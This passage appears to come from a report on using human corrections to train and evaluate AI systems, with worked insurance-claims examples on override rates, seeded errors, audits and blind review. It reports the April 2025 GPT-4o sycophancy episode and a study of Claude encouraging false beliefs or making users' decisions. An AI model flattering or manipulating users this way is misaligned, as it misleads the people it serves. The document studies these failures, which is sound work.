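Singh and colleagues would guard against this by testing the model on outcomes from patients whose data weren't used to train it. If the actions it ranks highest go with worse outcomes among these patients, its developers would reject the model and start again. The check is sensible but hard to carry out. Clinicians may refer sicker patients, who would do worse under any treatment, so a simple comparison could make the right choice look wrong.

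Once the system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the record gains no further evidence about it. The override rate may even fall, which looks like progress. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing recommendations the system now rates poorly, and tracking what it has stopped recommending. For an organisation that can't build the full framework, they suggest weighting overrides by experience or past performance and watching whether the advice drifts towards simpler actions. An insurer could check for this drift with a monthly count.

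### The types are guesses

All this is a proposal that grew out of work on one live medical system, and Singh and colleagues report that tests of the proposal's predictions are still under way. Its biggest weakness is that clinicians don't label their overrides, so the system has to infer the type of each one.

According to the paper, a small change in dose suggests context or judgment, while replacing the whole plan suggests protocol or capability. If a clinician regularly rejects one kind of recommendation that experienced colleagues accept, she may lack the skill to follow it. The system's classifier would combine such clues into a probability for each type. But the classifier depends on the estimates of value and skill, which depend on the classifier, and the paper doesn't show that the three converge on a stable answer.

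Suppose new handlers override a recommendation 100 times, 70 times because they lack confidence and 30 times because they rightly disagree. A classifier that gets each type right 80% of the time would label 38 overrides as judgment, but 14 of those would really be lack of confidence. It would also dismiss six real disagreements as lack of skill. Those errors may be tolerable, but a classifier that tends to choose "capability" whenever a junior person objects would be worse, because people could use that label to dismiss anyone who finds a fault in the system.

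Asking people for the reason helps, but more for some types of override than for others. "The customer told me something" is easy to admit, while "I wasn't comfortable settling this" is awkward, particularly if a manager might read it. A new handler who was uncomfortable therefore has a reason to say that she read the clause differently. Before the insurer lets inferred types affect training, it should have senior handlers read a sample of overrides, with the files, and see how often they agree with the classifier.

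### Teachers who under-corrected an AI's harsh marks

A harder problem is that people can make the wrong correction even when they have the information to make the right one. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a grading experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and half that an algorithm had, then asked what mark the work deserved.

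| Mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "algorithm" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was harsh, teachers who thought it came from an algorithm ended up 0.30 points further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). That difference is 22% of the colleague group's distance from the fair mark. When the mark was lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference, although the confidence interval includes effects of up to about 0.4 points in either direction.

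The explanation for this result is less convincing than the result itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent, but they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the human colleague's, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. The researchers collected these ratings after the teachers had given their own marks, and they describe the analysis as suggestive.

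The averages are more useful than the label for learning from corrections. If nearly all the teachers' marks lay between 5 and the fair mark, teachers in the algorithm group changed the AI's 5 to about 6.4 on average when the work deserved 8, and to about 3.8 when it deserved 2. A model trained on those corrections would improve, but its marks would still be biased toward its old mistakes. The framework treats a modification as a sign that the AI was roughly right. Reading the change from 5 to 6.4 that way would make the bias worse, because the AI was three points out.

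None of the five types describes a teacher who sees that a mark is wrong but only partly corrects it. The way the framework measures skill may not help either. Singh and colleagues suggest using credentials and experience as rough measures of skill until the system has enough data. In the grading experiment, teachers with a master's degree or doctorate were clearly more deferential to the harsh algorithm, by 0.44 points, while those with only a first degree showed no significant effect. The difference between the two groups is uncertain, but it doesn't support trusting the better-qualified teachers' corrections more.

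The checklist made this an unusually easy task, and marking an exercise in a survey differs from marking one's own students' work. If the errors were less obvious, teachers might rely on the algorithm more, or they might think harder. An insurer can check whether the AI's figure influences its handlers' corrections by having colleagues value some of the corrected claims without seeing that figure. If the AI proposed €500, handlers raised it to €640 on average, and the colleagues say €800, the corrections are too small to train on as they stand.

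### What a correction record should contain

Singh and colleagues propose recording seven things about each interaction: the case, the recommendation, the type of response, the action taken, the clinician, the organisation's circumstances and the later outcome. What the reviewer saw is also worth recording, because in the grading experiment a label was enough to change the correction. The table adapts the record to the €900 claim.

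| Field | Example | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case as the AI received it | Policy and invoice, but no call notes | Telling a misreading from missing information |
| The original output | €900, stated confidence 90%, with the model version | Reproducing the error after an edit or update |
| What the reviewer saw | The amount and an explanation, but no confidence | Checking what may have influenced her |
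| Her response and the final decision | Changed to €700 | The size and direction of the correction |
| The reason | "Wrong deductible" | Finding the part that needs fixing |
| The reviewer | A code, and her experience with home claims | Judging how strong the evidence is |
| Rules in force | The branch's limit on cash payments | Telling a local rule from an AI error |
| Why the claim reached a person | Low confidence, or a random sample | Knowing which other claims it represents |
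| The later outcome | The customer appealed and lost | Checking the reviewer as well as the AI |

The original output is easy to lose. If the handler types €700 over the €900 and the software saves only the new figure, the insurer can't tell afterwards that there was a correction. The same goes for a draft letter that a handler edits in place. Singh and colleagues recommend building this record-keeping into the system before it is used with its first patient, because adding it later is much harder.

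The software already has most of this information, so the handler only has to enter the reason. Singh and colleagues think that even ten seconds of extra input is too much for clinicians who see dozens of recommendations an hour. At ten seconds each, entering reasons for all 10,000 claims would take 28 hours a month, but entering them for only the 940 overrides would take less than three.

Outcomes need careful interpretation. Customers complain about getting too little but seldom about getting too much, so a lack of complaints about €900 payouts doesn't show that €900 was right. The insurer also sees only what followed from the decision it made. If a customer accepts €700, nobody learns whether she was entitled to more.

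### Which kind of feedback improves a model

The insurer also has to decide whether to ask the handler for a click, an edit or a sentence of explanation. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) tested four formats, first on people and then on models.

In the first part, participants had 30 minutes to check descriptions of up to 100 short video clips. Half of the descriptions contained errors. Each participant used only one of four formats: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing freely. The researchers analysed data from 136 participants, after excluding 13 others whose answers were poor.

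Yes-or-no answers were the quickest, followed by marking words. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no significant difference between the two overall. Free text scored highest on quality, partly because people could earn extra credit for adding correct details, which the quicker formats didn't allow. But in the final quarter of the session, people wrote faster and worse, and the quality of free text fell below that of marking or replacing words.

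In the second part, the researchers used the feedback to train two models that judge whether a description matches a video.

| Feedback | Accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy, Video-LLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free-text feedback ranked first for both models, and a plain yes or no did surprisingly well for how little effort it takes. Shahriari and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback is worthwhile when accuracy matters most and data is scarce, while quick judgments suit large volumes.

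I would not put much weight on the ranking. The test used only ten clips, and each format differs from the next by less than one clip. More seriously, the prompt for judging whether a description was accurate also contained the user's feedback. With yes-or-no feedback, this included the user's answer to the same question. The scores may therefore reflect how well the models read feedback more than how much they learned from it. An insurer's model, however, has to decide the next claim before any handler has commented on it.

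In a more useful side experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3, a language model, to turn the quick formats into full sentences, hoping to get the benefits of free text without the typing. This worked for replaced words, raising Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%. For yes-or-no answers, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because Llama 3 had no information about what was wrong with the description and made something up. These numbers have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, but the explanation is hard to dispute. A language model can't recover a reason that the reviewer never gave, and an insurer that asks one to write explanations for bare rejections will end up training on invented reasons.

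When a handler partially edits a payout, the edit already contains the handler's answer, so the insurer can ask for free-text comments on only a sample of overrides, preferably early in the shift.

### When good ratings reward bad behaviour

Ratings take less effort than any other feedback, but a widely reported failure in April 2025 shows what can go wrong with them. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later.

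OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company didn't report the effect of removing the ratings alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy they caused. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

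The review before release failed too. OpenAI had given the new version to a small group of users and compared it with the old one, using measures that included the same thumbs ratings. Users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. If a model learns to please people who give ratings, more ratings from similar people will only confirm that it pleases them.

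Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar problem in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for conversations in which Claude could *disempower* users by encouraging false beliefs or by making moral judgments or personal decisions for them. In one pattern, people asked Claude for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample.

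The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Where there were signs that harm had already happened, users who seemed to have acted against their own values gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, and many said they regretted sending a message. But users can only mark down a harm they have noticed, and those who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

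The study can't show that users liked these conversations because they were disempowering. People chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The effect on training is also less clear than the ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which predicts what people will prefer and supplies a training signal. It chose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the ones it had to choose from, so it neither rewarded the behaviour much nor discouraged it.

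Reviewers at work have a file to check, unlike someone asking a chatbot about a relationship, but their ratings can still mislead. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people who accepted more of a biased AI's wrong advice also tended to find its suggestions more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). If the insurer asked handlers to rate recommendations, the highest ratings might come from the handlers who had missed the most errors. It would be better to ask them something they can check in the file, such as whether the deductible is right.

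### Why training and testing need separate corrections

Suppose the insurer retrains its AI on the month's final decisions, then measures the new model against those same decisions. After review, 780 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, because handlers missed 320 of the AI's errors and wrongly changed 460 of its correct recommendations. The table compares three models on those claims.

| Model | Agreement with the final decisions | Share actually right |
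| --- | --- | --- |
| The current AI | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| A model that reproduces every final decision | 100% | 92.2% |
| A perfect model | 92.2% | 100% |

A model that has copied the handlers' mistakes gets full marks on the test, well above a model that makes none. This is partly because a model can memorise the answers it trained on. The insurer can deal with that by setting some claims aside for the test before training. It should set aside whole events instead of single claims, because if half of 200 nearly identical hailstorm claims go into training, the model can answer the other half largely from memory.

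Setting claims aside for testing doesn't deal with the handlers' blind spots. If they regularly miss the same outdated exclusion, their final decisions on both the training and test claims contain that mistake, and a model that learns it will still score well on the test. The test therefore needs answers from outside that review, such as decisions by senior handlers who haven't seen the AI's recommendation. Singh and colleagues follow the same principle by training on clinicians' choices but checking the result against patients' outcomes.

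A test made up only of corrected errors also misses any new errors the retrained model makes. Suppose the model fixes 300 of the 480 errors that handlers caught, but gets 400 claims wrong that the old one got right. It looks 63% better on the corrected errors, but its total errors have risen from 800 to 900. The test therefore has to include claims that handlers accepted. A small set of old corrections is still worth keeping to check that faults the engineers have repaired don't come back.

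A test becomes less reliable as engineers reuse it to choose between versions of a model. If they try 20 versions that each get 92% of claims right but make different mistakes, the highest scorer will typically get about 97% on a test of 100 claims. The extra five points are luck, and the insurer will find out when customers start to complain. The engineers should choose between versions on one set of claims and keep another for a final check. Once they have used a test claim to make decisions about the model, they can move it into the training data and replace it with a new one, but they can't use it for testing again after that.

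## Estimating error rates from reviewed cases

The seventh condition is that the record of reviews supports estimates of error. The easiest figure to take from the record is the *override rate*, the share of all recommendations that reviewers override. This rate differs from the AI's error rate because it also depends on how well the reviewers work, and it can fall while the AI gets worse.

In this example, the insurer's handlers are more careful than before. They still catch 60% of errors but override only 2% of correct recommendations instead of 5%. The table compares an ordinary month with one in which the AI makes more errors and tired handlers catch fewer of them.

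| | Ordinary month | Bad month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI errors in 10,000 claims | 800 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 480 | 400 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 184 | 180 |
| Override rate | 6.64% | 5.80% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 504 | 780 |

Wrong decisions rise by 55%, yet a manager who followed the override rate would think the AI had improved.

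The override rate also depends on which claims the handlers see. If the AI alone starts deciding the 6,000 claims it rated at 99% confidence, the handlers see only the harder 4,000 and override 11.9% of them, although neither they nor the AI has changed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a similar effect in American health insurance, where treatment often needs the insurer's approval in advance. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. The remaining requests are more doubtful, so these insurers may report lower approval rates than their competitors.

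Published figures for software that detects bleeding in the brain show how far a tool's override rate can be from its error rate. A tool's overall error rate must lie between its false positive rate and its false negative rate, because every scan either shows a bleed or doesn't. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* gives Viz.ai's tool a false positive rate of 3.9% and a false negative rate of 15.0%, but users overrode it 21.6% of the time. For seven of the tools, the override rate was higher than both of these error rates. Some of that gap may come from differences in how hospitals count overrides.

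An override rate can also match the true error rate by chance. If handlers miss 320 of the 800 errors and wrongly override 320 correct recommendations, they still make 800 overrides, so the override rate is exactly 8%, the same as the error rate.

### Correcting the override rate

The override rate mixes two kinds of override. With an error rate of *e*, a catch rate of *c* and a false override rate of *f*, the override rate *o* is

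*o* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Subtracting *f* from both sides leaves *o* − *f* = *e* × (*c* − *f*), so

*e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

This correctly gives (6.64 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 8%, in the ordinary month and (5.8 − 2) / (40 − 2), or 10%, in the bad month.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Researchers now use it when one language model grades another's output, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for that case. The correction requires the catch rate to be higher than the false override rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the two were equal, handlers would override right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, and their overrides would carry no information about errors.

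The correction is unreliable when a reviewer overrides wrong and right recommendations at similar rates. If those rates are 12% and 10%, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the overall override rate moves the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that uncertainty can grow sharply in such cases.

The correction also fails when reviewers override almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker for AI agents that carry out transactions. The checker found about one in five defects, and in one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the corrected defect rate is zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

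The insurer also needs to measure the rates again as conditions change. If it used the ordinary month's 60% catch rate in the bad month, it would estimate an error rate of 6.6% when the true rate was 10%.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The insurer can't calculate the catch rate from the review record alone, because a missed error looks the same there as a correct recommendation. It can measure the rate by placing *seeded errors*, recommendations it knows are wrong, in the queue. It has to leave these out when it calculates the override rate.

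If handlers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 50% to 70%. With an override rate of 6.64%, the error rate is then between 6.8% and 9.7%, or 680 to 970 wrong recommendations a month. Catching 240 of 400 would narrow the error rate range to between 7.4% and 8.7%.

These ranges treat the false override rate as known, but the insurer has to measure that too, using recommendations it knows are right. A small error in this rate changes the estimate more than an equal error in the catch rate. If handlers override 4 of 200 such recommendations, the false override rate could be from 0.8% to 5.0%, and the estimated error rate from 3% to 10%, even if the catch rate is exactly 60%. With 40 overrides in 2,000, the estimated error rate ranges from 6.9% to 8.8%.

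*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in both rates and a method for choosing how many known cases of each kind to collect. At the insurer's rates, the best mix is about three right recommendations for every wrong one, so planting only errors would misdirect its effort.

Comparing two months is harder still. Suppose handlers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors in the bad month. The estimated error rate is then between 7.9% and 13.1%, which overlaps with the ordinary month's range, so the insurer can't be sure that the AI got worse. It can be fairly sure that its handlers got worse at catching errors, because a fall from 60 catches to 40 is unlikely to be chance. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports the same difficulty with 48 human-checked cases for each of two conditions. The corrected difference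 between the conditions had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so the true difference could be in either direction.

With even fewer known cases, the corrected figures can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited whether language models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the two rates was estimated from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero.

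### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The calculation works only if handlers catch seeded errors as often as real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues described earlier, crowdworkers caught 82% of swapped digits but only 31% of errors about the reporting rules. If the insurer's handlers caught seeded errors at the same rates, it would estimate an error rate of 5.8% by planting only swapped digits and 16% by planting only rule errors, although the true rate is 8%.

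People who plant errors may find it easier to insert something wrong than to remove something important. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI review systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. It is unknown how closely the planted errors match real ones. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, so the catch rates alone aren't enough to estimate a true error rate from the rate of flagged errors.

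The insurer's seeded errors should therefore include omissions, such as a recommendation that doesn't mention the exclusion clause that decides the claim. Real mistakes from past claims are a better source than invented ones, unless they all come from handlers' overrides, since handlers have already shown they can catch those. The seeded errors should also include mistakes found through audits or complaints.

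A new model may need new seeded errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that measured rates can be reused across models only if the judge performs equally well on each model's output. If an update removes the AI's obvious mistakes, handlers will catch a smaller share of those that remain, and a catch rate measured on the old mistakes will make the new model look better than it is.

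The measured catch rate also depends on where the seeded errors enter the system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers place flaws throughout the work of their AI agents and report the share that both automatic monitors and human reviewers miss. If the insurer had planted errors only in the 4,000 less certain claims, it would have measured a 60% catch rate. But 120 of the 800 errors are in claims with 99% confidence, and if handlers never see those claims, they catch only 51% of all errors.

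### Planting errors in live work

Airports have the most developed programme of this kind. *Threat image projection* adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of real passengers' baggage. It gives security officers regular practice and feedback, which they would otherwise hardly get because real threats are rare. It also measures each officer's *hit rate*, the share of planted threats detected. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

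Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The airport's average hit rate was 88%. After adjusting for deliberately including extra missed images, they estimated that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag.

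If officers learn to spot these flaws, the hit rate will overstate how well they find real weapons. Worse, they may start looking for signs of a fake instead of threats. The study measured how realistic the images looked but not how much the flaws raised the hit rate, so the size of this effect is unknown. An insurer would face the same risk if its planted claims all had round amounts or unusually old dates.

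Planting errors in live work also raises ethical questions, because a real customer could lose money if a handler misses a planted refusal. The insurer can avoid this by using copies of closed claims and having the software cancel any decision on them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives backdoored code as an example of a seeded flaw. The same safeguard is essential there, since a missed backdoor could otherwise end up in a working product.

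Handlers should know that the insurer plants errors, though not where. They would probably find out anyway, and a secret test could make them less willing to report doubts. The insurer should tell them about each planted error soon after they decide the claim, as airports do, so that they learn from it. Reviewing a hundred planted claims a month, at five minutes each, would take about eight hours.

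Using the results to judge individual handlers is harder to defend. If each handler gets ten planted errors, one who catches 60% of errors on average would catch four or fewer about one time in six. An insurer that disciplined handlers for scoring that low would punish many of them for bad luck.

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, an essay on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) recommends planting known errors and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. That could work for a whole team, because luck affects a team's results much less than one person's.

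### Cases with no answer to check

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but they can't show whether a claim was right if its correct answer was never learned. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem using bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. The known outcomes therefore come from people whom judges considered safe to release, and an algorithm that does well on them might do badly on those who were detained.

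Outcomes can be missing because nobody reviewed the case or because the action someone took made the outcome hard to observe. The insurer has both problems. It doesn't know whether the AI was right on claims that no handler checked, and it seldom learns whether a refusal was wrong unless the customer appeals.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from small loans. When a loan officer approved an application that the AI would have refused, the lender could see whether the borrower repaid. But when the officer refused an application that the AI would have approved, no loan was made, so the lender couldn't see whether the applicant would have repaid. If 100 applicants were refused in this way, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted if given loans.

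Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between decision-makers to get around the problem. Say a lenient officer approves 90 of 100 applicants and a strict one approves 80 of another 100. The AI removes the ten loans it rates riskiest from the lenient officer's 90. If four of the remaining 80 borrowers defaulted, compared with eight of the strict officer's 80, the AI's selection was better. This requires the two officers to have similar applicants, which the lender can arrange by assigning applications at random.

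D'Amour also explains newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on trials in which some officers get AI advice and others don't. Such a trial can measure the difference between the two groups despite the missing outcomes. It can give only a range for the AI working alone, but combining both groups makes that range narrower than the 2017 method does.

Appeals reveal little about the cases that nobody appealed, as health insurance shows. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined 19 private insurers that provide Medicare coverage. In June 2024 they refused 12% of requests for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of 1,000 refusals, the insurers reversed 171 and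 upheld nine, and nobody appealed the other 820. If every reversal corrected an error, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 17% to 99%.

People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. KFF adds that some reversals may happen because the original request was missing paperwork. In its figures for 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, the private form of Medicare, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may make these insurers more willing to reverse refusals. A reversal rate therefore depends on the appeals process as well as on the original decisions.

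### Audits, weights and blind review

A *random audit* is the simplest remedy. The insurer picks 400 of the month's 10,000 claims at random, and senior handlers decide them from scratch. If they are always right and find 32 AI errors, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 11.1%. At €30 a claim, this costs €12,000. An audit doesn't require anyone to invent realistic mistakes, but its interval is wider than the one from 100 seeded errors, because the insurer uses those to interpret 10,000 reviews it already has.

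The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has audited refusals in this way. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* describes a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, with refusals from some groups more likely to be selected than others. Experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records for some. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2024, insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that patients appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The years differ, so the comparison is rough, but an analyst who assumed that all refusals resembled the appealed ones would probably greatly overestimate how many were wrong.

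*Weighting by the chance of review* lets the insurer concentrate on doubtful claims without distorting the estimated error rate. Suppose senior handlers check all 1,500 claims that the AI rated at 80% confidence, a random fifth of those at 90% and a random twentieth of those at 99%.

| Stated confidence | Claims checked | Chance of review | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
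| 80% | 1,500 | 100% | 380 | 380 |
| 90% | 500 | 20% | 60 | 300 |
| 99% | 300 | 5% | 6 | 120 |

Reviewers find 446 errors in 2,300 claims, or 19.4%, which is far above the AI's true error rate. Dividing each group's errors by that group's chance of review gives 800 errors in 10,000 claims, or 8%. Each error found in the 99% group counts as 20, so finding nine there by chance, instead of six, would add 60 errors to the total.

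The insurer can also start from a prediction and use the checked claims to correct it. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the estimate for one case as

*g* + (*S* / π) × (*Y* − *g*)

where *g* is the predicted value, *Y* the value a person finds, π the chance of review, and *S* is 1 if someone reviewed the case and 0 otherwise. Going by the AI's stated confidence, the insurer would predict 610 errors. The checked claims contain 80 more errors than predicted in the 80% group, ten more in the 90% group and three more in the 99% group. Dividing by the chance of review turns these into 80, 50 and 60, and the total is again 800.

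This works even with bad predictions because *S* / π averages 1 over many random samples, so the predictions cancel out and leave the human answers. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, as long as they distinguish between claims within a group. In tests on three sets of social-science texts, Wang and Li used language models' full probabilities as predictions instead of only their top choice. With direct correction, this reduced the error in the statistical results by between 3.4% and 20.8%.

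Weighting fails if some claims had no chance of review. If handlers pick whatever looks odd, nobody knows each claim's chance of review, and claims that never look odd have none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) is about a related problem, in which experts all make the same decision on a kind of case, leaving no outcomes from the opposite decision. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an exact estimate requires that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome, and that this chance depends only on recorded information. Otherwise, the data can give only a range.

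*Blind review* keeps the auditors from repeating the handlers' mistakes. If the auditors of the 400 random claims saw the AI's recommendations and behaved like the ordinary handlers, they would override about 6.6% of them, and the insurer would get the same misleading error rate as before.

Blind auditors make mistakes too. If each claim has only two possible decisions and the auditors are right on 90% of claims, they will disagree with the AI on about 66 of the 400, or 16.4%. Of those disagreements, 29 are AI errors and 37 are auditor errors. Because the auditors disagree with 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, the correction formula puts the AI's error rate at (16.4 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 8%. A panel could also settle the 66 disagreements, but it would miss the three claims on which the auditor and the AI made the same mistake.

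If ordinary handlers have already decided the same 400 claims, the audit also measures their catch rate on real errors. If they overrode 19 of the 32 errors, the catch rate is 59%, with an interval from 42% to 74%. This estimate is less precise than one from 100 planted errors, but an insurer could run both tests and compare the results. If handlers catch 85% of planted errors and 59% of real ones, the planted errors are too easy to catch.

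### Test answers that drift towards the model

A test of the AI also needs answers from outside ordinary review, or the score can be too high. In the bad month, the AI is right on 90% of claims, but handlers accept 94.2% of its recommendations. If the test treats the handlers' decisions as correct, the AI scores 94.2% instead of 90%.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this drift in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, participants assigned themes to 200 passages from conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources. Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Participants either worked without suggestions or saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options on the screen.

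When people worked alone, 40% of GPT-4's suggestions matched the majority's choices, compared with between 81% and 87% when people saw the suggestions. The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against each group's answers using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same labels scored 0.47 against the unaided answers and 0.79 against the answers from people who had seen the plain list.

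Seeing GPT-4's list also changed the conclusions someone might draw from the conversations. Unaided people found the theme of basing a vaccine decision on data in four passages, while people who had seen the list found it in 19. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggestions without help and on 38% when the screen highlighted them. A researcher could easily mistake that rise in agreement for better quality.

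Identifying themes requires interpretation, and unaided crowdworkers often disagreed, so their answers can't be treated as ground truth either. Some suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would have overlooked. Experts might also have been less swayed by the suggestions. But nobody can tell from the assisted answers how much of the higher score was real, and the suggestions didn't save time.

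*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges the same flaw in the human labels used to check its automatic judge, because the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. European law addresses a version of this problem. The duties of an AI provider that Shojaei and colleagues list include ensuring that biased outputs don't influence feedback loops.

The insurer should therefore mark which answers in its records came from blind review, and test the AI only on those. This also keeps comparisons between models fair, because answers that handlers wrote while looking at one model's recommendations will favour that model.

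### Overrides as an alarm and as a target

Override rates can still be useful as a warning, even when they are much lower than the error rate. In the last part of the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, every recommendation was wrong and participants overrode 58% of them. In the first part, their accuracy of 81% implies that they overrode between 9% and 29%. Someone who saw everyone's answers together would have noticed that overrides had at least doubled. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools that also track changes in the mix of patients and in how common a condition is.

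An alarm needs a closer look before anyone acts on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital programme that found one warning firing by accident whenever an outpatient provider opened a patient's record. It also notes that override rates for that warning depend on the number of patients and how ill they are.

An average override rate can also hide problems. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends separate override rates for each specialty, ward and level of seniority. If experienced handlers override 11% of recommendations and new handlers override 2%, and both groups handle the same number of claims, the average of 6.5% looks normal but describes neither group.

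It also helps to record when each error is found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do this for random samples of their AI-generated research and code, noting whether a person reviewed the output, how serious the defect was, and whether it was found during review, before production or afterwards. If the insurer's handlers catch 480 errors and customers later reveal another 120, the catch rate is at most 80%, since other errors may never be found.

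Override rates become much less useful once they are a target. Suppose a manager who wants fewer delays tells the careful handlers to override no more than 5% of claims. They have to drop 164 of their 664 overrides. If they choose these at random, they let through 119 errors and avoid 45 mistakes of their own, so wrong decisions rise from 504 to 578. The result could easily be worse, because handlers may drop the overrides that take the most work, and those may catch the hardest errors.

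A minimum override rate does even more harm. If the manager asks for a rate of at least 10% to prove that handlers are paying attention, the handlers need another 336 overrides. If they choose these at random from the claims they would have accepted, they catch about 12 more errors but overturn about 324 correct decisions. The number of wrong decisions rises to about 817, more than the 800 the AI would have made without review.

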